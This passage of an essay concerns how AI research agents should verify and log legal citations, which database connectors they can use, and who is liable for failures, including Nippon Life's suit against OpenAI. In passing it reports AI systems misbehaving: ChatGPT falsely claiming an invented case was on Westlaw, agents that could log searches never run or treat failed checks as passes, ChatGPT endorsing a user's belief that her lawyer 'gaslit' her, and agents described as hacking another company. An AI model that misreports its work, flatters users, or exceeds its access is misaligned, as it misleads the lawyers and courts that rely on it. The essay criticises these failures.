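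The revised memo would tell the lawyer that the daughter's request for a death sentence was an error under *Booth*. It would also say that a new hearing is uncertain until someone researches how Oklahoma's courts decide whether that error was harmless.

### What to log and when to stop

A reader can't tell from a finished memo whether the agent opened *Payne* or guessed. Filevine's brief checker offers a starting point for a log. For each citation, LegalTech Monitor reports, it shows the claim, the citation, what the software found in the opinion, and a status such as "verified", "suspect" or "mischaracterized". A research agent's log also needs the date of the search, the later decisions it read and the conclusions that depend on the claim. An entry from the memo might look like this:

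| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Juries may not hear relatives' opinions about the sentence |
| Citation | *Booth v. Maryland*, 482 U.S. 496 (1987) |
| Record and date | CourtListener, 5 December 2026 |
| Later decisions read | *Payne*, *Bosse*, and the 30 newest Oklahoma opinions citing *Booth* |
| Result | Supported; overruled in part on another point |
| Conclusions affected | Request for a death sentence; prospect of a new hearing |
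| Not done | No citator search; older Oklahoma opinions not read |

Software should write the factual entries from the searches the agent ran. If the language model writes them from memory, it can report a search that never happened, much as ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that an invented case was on Westlaw. The model still has to write the result, which is a judgment, but a reviewer can compare it with the recorded passages.

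An agent should stop and report an unfinished check when it can't get the full text, has no access to a record of how later work treated the source, finds sources it can't reconcile, or runs out of time or money. It should never count an unfinished check as a pass. If the missing check could change the main conclusion, the agent should withhold that conclusion. Otherwise, it can deliver the report with the gap marked beside the claim.

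Readers would ignore the warnings if there were too many, so each one should state what remains to be done. A lawyer who reads "Could not verify *Booth*" has to start again, but she can finish the check in a few minutes if the warning reads "Run *Booth* through Shepard's or KeyCite for Oklahoma decisions before 2015."

### How agents reach case databases and citators

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic, lets an AI assistant query outside databases while it works. On 12 May 2026, Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, used it to connect to Anthropic's Claude, according to LawNext's *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026).

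The CourtListener connector is free to anyone with an account. Its functions include searching opinions, verifying citations and finding later cases that cite a decision (O'Diah (2026), *AI Tools and Assistants such as Claude Can Now Connect to CourtListener*, Free Law Project). It works with Claude and ChatGPT (Free Law Project, *Using the CourtListener MCP in Claude, ChatGPT, and Other AI Assistants*) and, since August, with a Google product for lawyers (Whiston (2026), *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*). An agent can set an alert for new citations of a case, which would help keep a memo current after delivery.

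These functions cover the existence check and give the agent text for checking quotations and support. For the validity check, they provide only a list of later cases, though Free Law Project is building a free AI citator. As a first experiment, Free Law Project (2025) set out to test whether AI could identify 149 overruled Supreme Court opinions in a set of about 1,000. According to *Our 2025 Director's Letter*, the organization planned to launch the citator in 2026, and in May O'Diah still described it as unfinished.

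Thomson Reuters has a citator, KeyCite, but doesn't let Claude query it directly. Its *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector* describes a pilot for paying subscribers with a single tool for legal work, "Ask CoCounsel". Claude sends a question to CoCounsel, the company's own AI assistant, and gets back a report with links. Thomson Reuters (2026) advertises that CoCounsel draws on 1.4 billion KeyCite signals and a "citation ledger" that traces each source. But Claude receives another AI system's account of the law, and the connector's documentation lists no tool for fetching the KeyCite entries behind it. A short research task takes several minutes. At five minutes each, separate queries about 40 authorities would take more than three hours if run one after another.

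LexisNexis is more restrictive. Its *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since 5 June, forbid customers from letting an outside autonomous agent log in to or query its services without written permission. A lawyer who gives her agent her Lexis password so that it can run Shepard's without that permission breaks the contract. CRIV Blog's *LexisNexis Semiannual Update January 2025* (2026) describes one authorised route, a paid add-on that lets customers build Shepard's into their own systems. Another is LexisNexis's own AI product, which flags citations it cannot verify against the company's sources, according to LawNext's *LexisNexis Expands Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026).

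In *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI*, LexisNexis's technology chief, Dickason (2026), explains the company's caution. He says a connector fails its test if the outside model adds its own citations or interpretations, or if readers could mistake those additions for LexisNexis material. He denies that this is a "competitive posture", though LexisNexis sells a rival product. The concern is still reasonable, since a lawyer needs to know which statements came from Shepard's. A log that records the origin of every statement would address it without keeping outside agents away from the citator.

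A citator subscription doesn't guarantee accuracy. LexisNexis supplies its services "as is", makes users responsible for verifying AI output, and excludes liability for errors and omissions. If Shepard's, its citator, missed an overruling and a firm paying $6,000 a year lost $200,000 as a result, another clause would limit the firm's claim to $6,000 even if a court refused to enforce the exclusion.

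### Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI

The best-known attempt to hold a developer responsible for AI legal work began on 4 March 2026, when Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago (Nippon Life, 2026). Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and given up any right to sue over it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the settlement prevented it.

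*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes Nippon's allegation that a litigant uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits. At least one filing contained a fabricated citation.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing her to break the settlement, aiding her abuse of the courts, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, as reported in *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

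In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026)). It also argued that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026)), and that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that two of the claims require. Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and monitors chats, and that product liability law makes a company responsible for its tool. Nippon later pointed out that OpenAI had itself described agents that hacked another company as "hyperfocused" on a goal. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when Kalish described the arguments, and no ruling on the motion has been reported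 since.

OpenAI can promote ChatGPT as a help to people without lawyers and also describe it as a mere word predictor without contradicting itself, though Kalish disagrees. A legal textbook also helps people without intending anything. The stronger point for Nippon is that product liability usually doesn't depend on intent. But product liability is not among the three claims in its complaint, so the judge may never decide that question.

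A win for Nippon might do little for citation checking. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, which treats the case as one about product design, argues that hallucination was not the underlying failure. An unlicensed person who gives legal advice breaks the licensing law even if the advice is correct. If a court applied that law to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have more reason to make it refuse legal questions than to make it check its answers.

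Others are making the licensing argument outside law. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents allege ChatGPT in effect practised medicine by designing a schedule for their daughter to reduce her epilepsy drug. When Nippon sued, New York legislators were considering a bill that would let users sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

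### Who could answer for a failure

Four parties might be responsible when an agent's unchecked source causes harm, and the law is much clearer about some than others:

| Party | Possible legal basis | How settled it is |
|---|---|---|
| User who signs or files | Rule 11, conduct rules, malpractice | Established for lawyers; Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves |
| Deployer | Firm liability under Rule 11, supervision rules, contract, negligence | Established for law firms; little case law on other deployers |
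| Tool vendor | Contract, misrepresentation, perhaps product liability | Vendors' terms exclude or cap many claims; apparently untested for a citator used by an agent |
| Model developer | Product liability, or claims like Nippon's | Undecided |

A small Canadian case gives some guidance on deployers outside law firms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would fit a company that presents an agent's research to customers as its own.

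### One signer or shared responsibility

When responsibility stays with the human signer, the judge knows whom to question, and the signer can't answer by blaming a database. The signer also knows what the document is for, which a developer usually doesn't. The same summary of *Booth* might go into a student's notes or a death penalty appeal. LawNext reported that Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' technology chief, wrote that legal work "ends when someone can put their name on it". His company sells the product he recommends for that last stage, but his description matches the law on court filings.

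Broad liability could also hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. A developer who risks a lawsuit over every wrong answer may stop its AI from answering legal questions, including those it would have got right.

The case for sharing responsibility is that the signer controls very little of the system. The developer and deployer decide whether the agent can reach a citator, whether it logs its searches and how it reports a failed one. One of them can correct a fault for every user at once. If 10,000 lawyers use an agent that treats a failed citator search as a clean result, fixing the software takes far less work than having each lawyer discover the fault. Under terms like LexisNexis's, the company has little financial reason to fix it quickly.

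Rule 11 already makes law firms share the penalty in most cases, but this does not reduce the duty of the lawyer who signed the filing. Similarly, holding a research agent's deployer or vendor responsible need not excuse a lawyer who failed to read the cited cases.

One workable way to divide liability, though not current law, would be to keep the lawyer who signs a filing fully answerable to the court but let her recover damages from a vendor whose software falsely reported a completed check. If the software's log marked an overruled case "not checked", the lawyer should have caught it. She would have a much stronger complaint against the vendor if the log listed a Shepard's search that never took place. Vendors could still disclaim honest editorial errors, which occur even in carefully edited citators.

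### Where the comparison with lawyers breaks down

An agent can't lose a licence or pay a fine. Lawyers need a threat of punishment because they can skip a check, but a deployer can program an agent to withhold its report until the checks have run. Rodriguez writes that the law professor Raymond Brescia draws a similar distinction between sanctions, which follow a bad filing, and rules that apply before anyone files. Penalties would still matter for the deployer, who can switch the checks off to save money.

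Most fields have no citator, which makes it harder to check whether a source still holds. Scientists have lists of retracted papers, but no authority rules that a theory is wrong. History, journalism and market research have even less. An agent working in those fields can search for later work that cites or contradicts a source, but finding none is weak evidence that the source still holds. It should report "no retraction found, and two later studies contradict it" instead of "valid". The existence, quotation and support checks carry over much better because they require only the source itself.

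Opposing lawyers and judges also read court filings, and they found many of the invented citations. A company's internal report may have no hostile reader, so an error in it could survive for years. This is a reason to have someone other than the agent's user check a sample of the work, even when no court will see it.

People can't read fast enough to check everything agents can produce. If an organisation's agents write 100 reports a day with 40 citations each, checking one day's output at five minutes per citation would take 333 hours, or a full day's work for about 42 people. Some law firms are adding human checks anyway. LegalTech Monitor reports that one large firm requires three sign-offs before any filing, and an associate must attest to having checked every citation and holding.

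Sampling helps measure how often an agent's citations are faulty, but it does not show that a particular report's citations are sound. If 5% of citations are faulty, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty citation (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The organisation would then know that it has a problem, but it would have read only 59 of that day's 4,000 citations, about 200 of which would be faulty.

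### Matching checks to stakes

Full checking can also cost more than the error. Leaving aside time spent on false alarms, a check is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the citation is wrong, *d* is the share of such errors that the check catches, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that 2% of citations are wrong and a check catches 80% of them. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends five minutes, the check costs $25 and pays for itself when the error would cost more than about $1,560. An automatic lookup that costs ten cents and catches the same share pays for itself at $6.25. On these invented but plausible numbers, an agent should run automatic checks on nearly everything, and people should read where a mistake would be expensive.

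The person doing this calculation may not bear the loss. Dela Torre's filings cost Nippon money, and a client can lose a case over a citation that saved the lawyer five minutes. A deployer should therefore count losses to other people in *L*, and set the level of checking before the agent starts, when nobody is yet under pressure to finish. The levels might be:

| Use | What the agent does | What a person does |
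|---|---|---|
| Background reading for the person who asked | Looks up every source and marks unfinished checks | Opens any source she decides to rely on |
| Advice or a publication that others will rely on | Runs the whole procedure and keeps a log | Reads the sources behind each main conclusion, and every failed or unfinished check |
| A court filing, or a decision that is hard to reverse | Repeats the search for later treatment just before use | Reads every authority |

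The last entry is a requirement for court filings. Under *Park v. Kim*, a lawyer in the Second Circuit can't skip reading an authority just because the effort would outweigh the likely loss. The other levels are a matter of judgment.

A document can also move from one level to another, as the AI-generated outline in *Lacey* did when it became part of a brief. If the log is kept with the document, the next reader can see that the agent checked the document only for background use and can finish the checks before filing.
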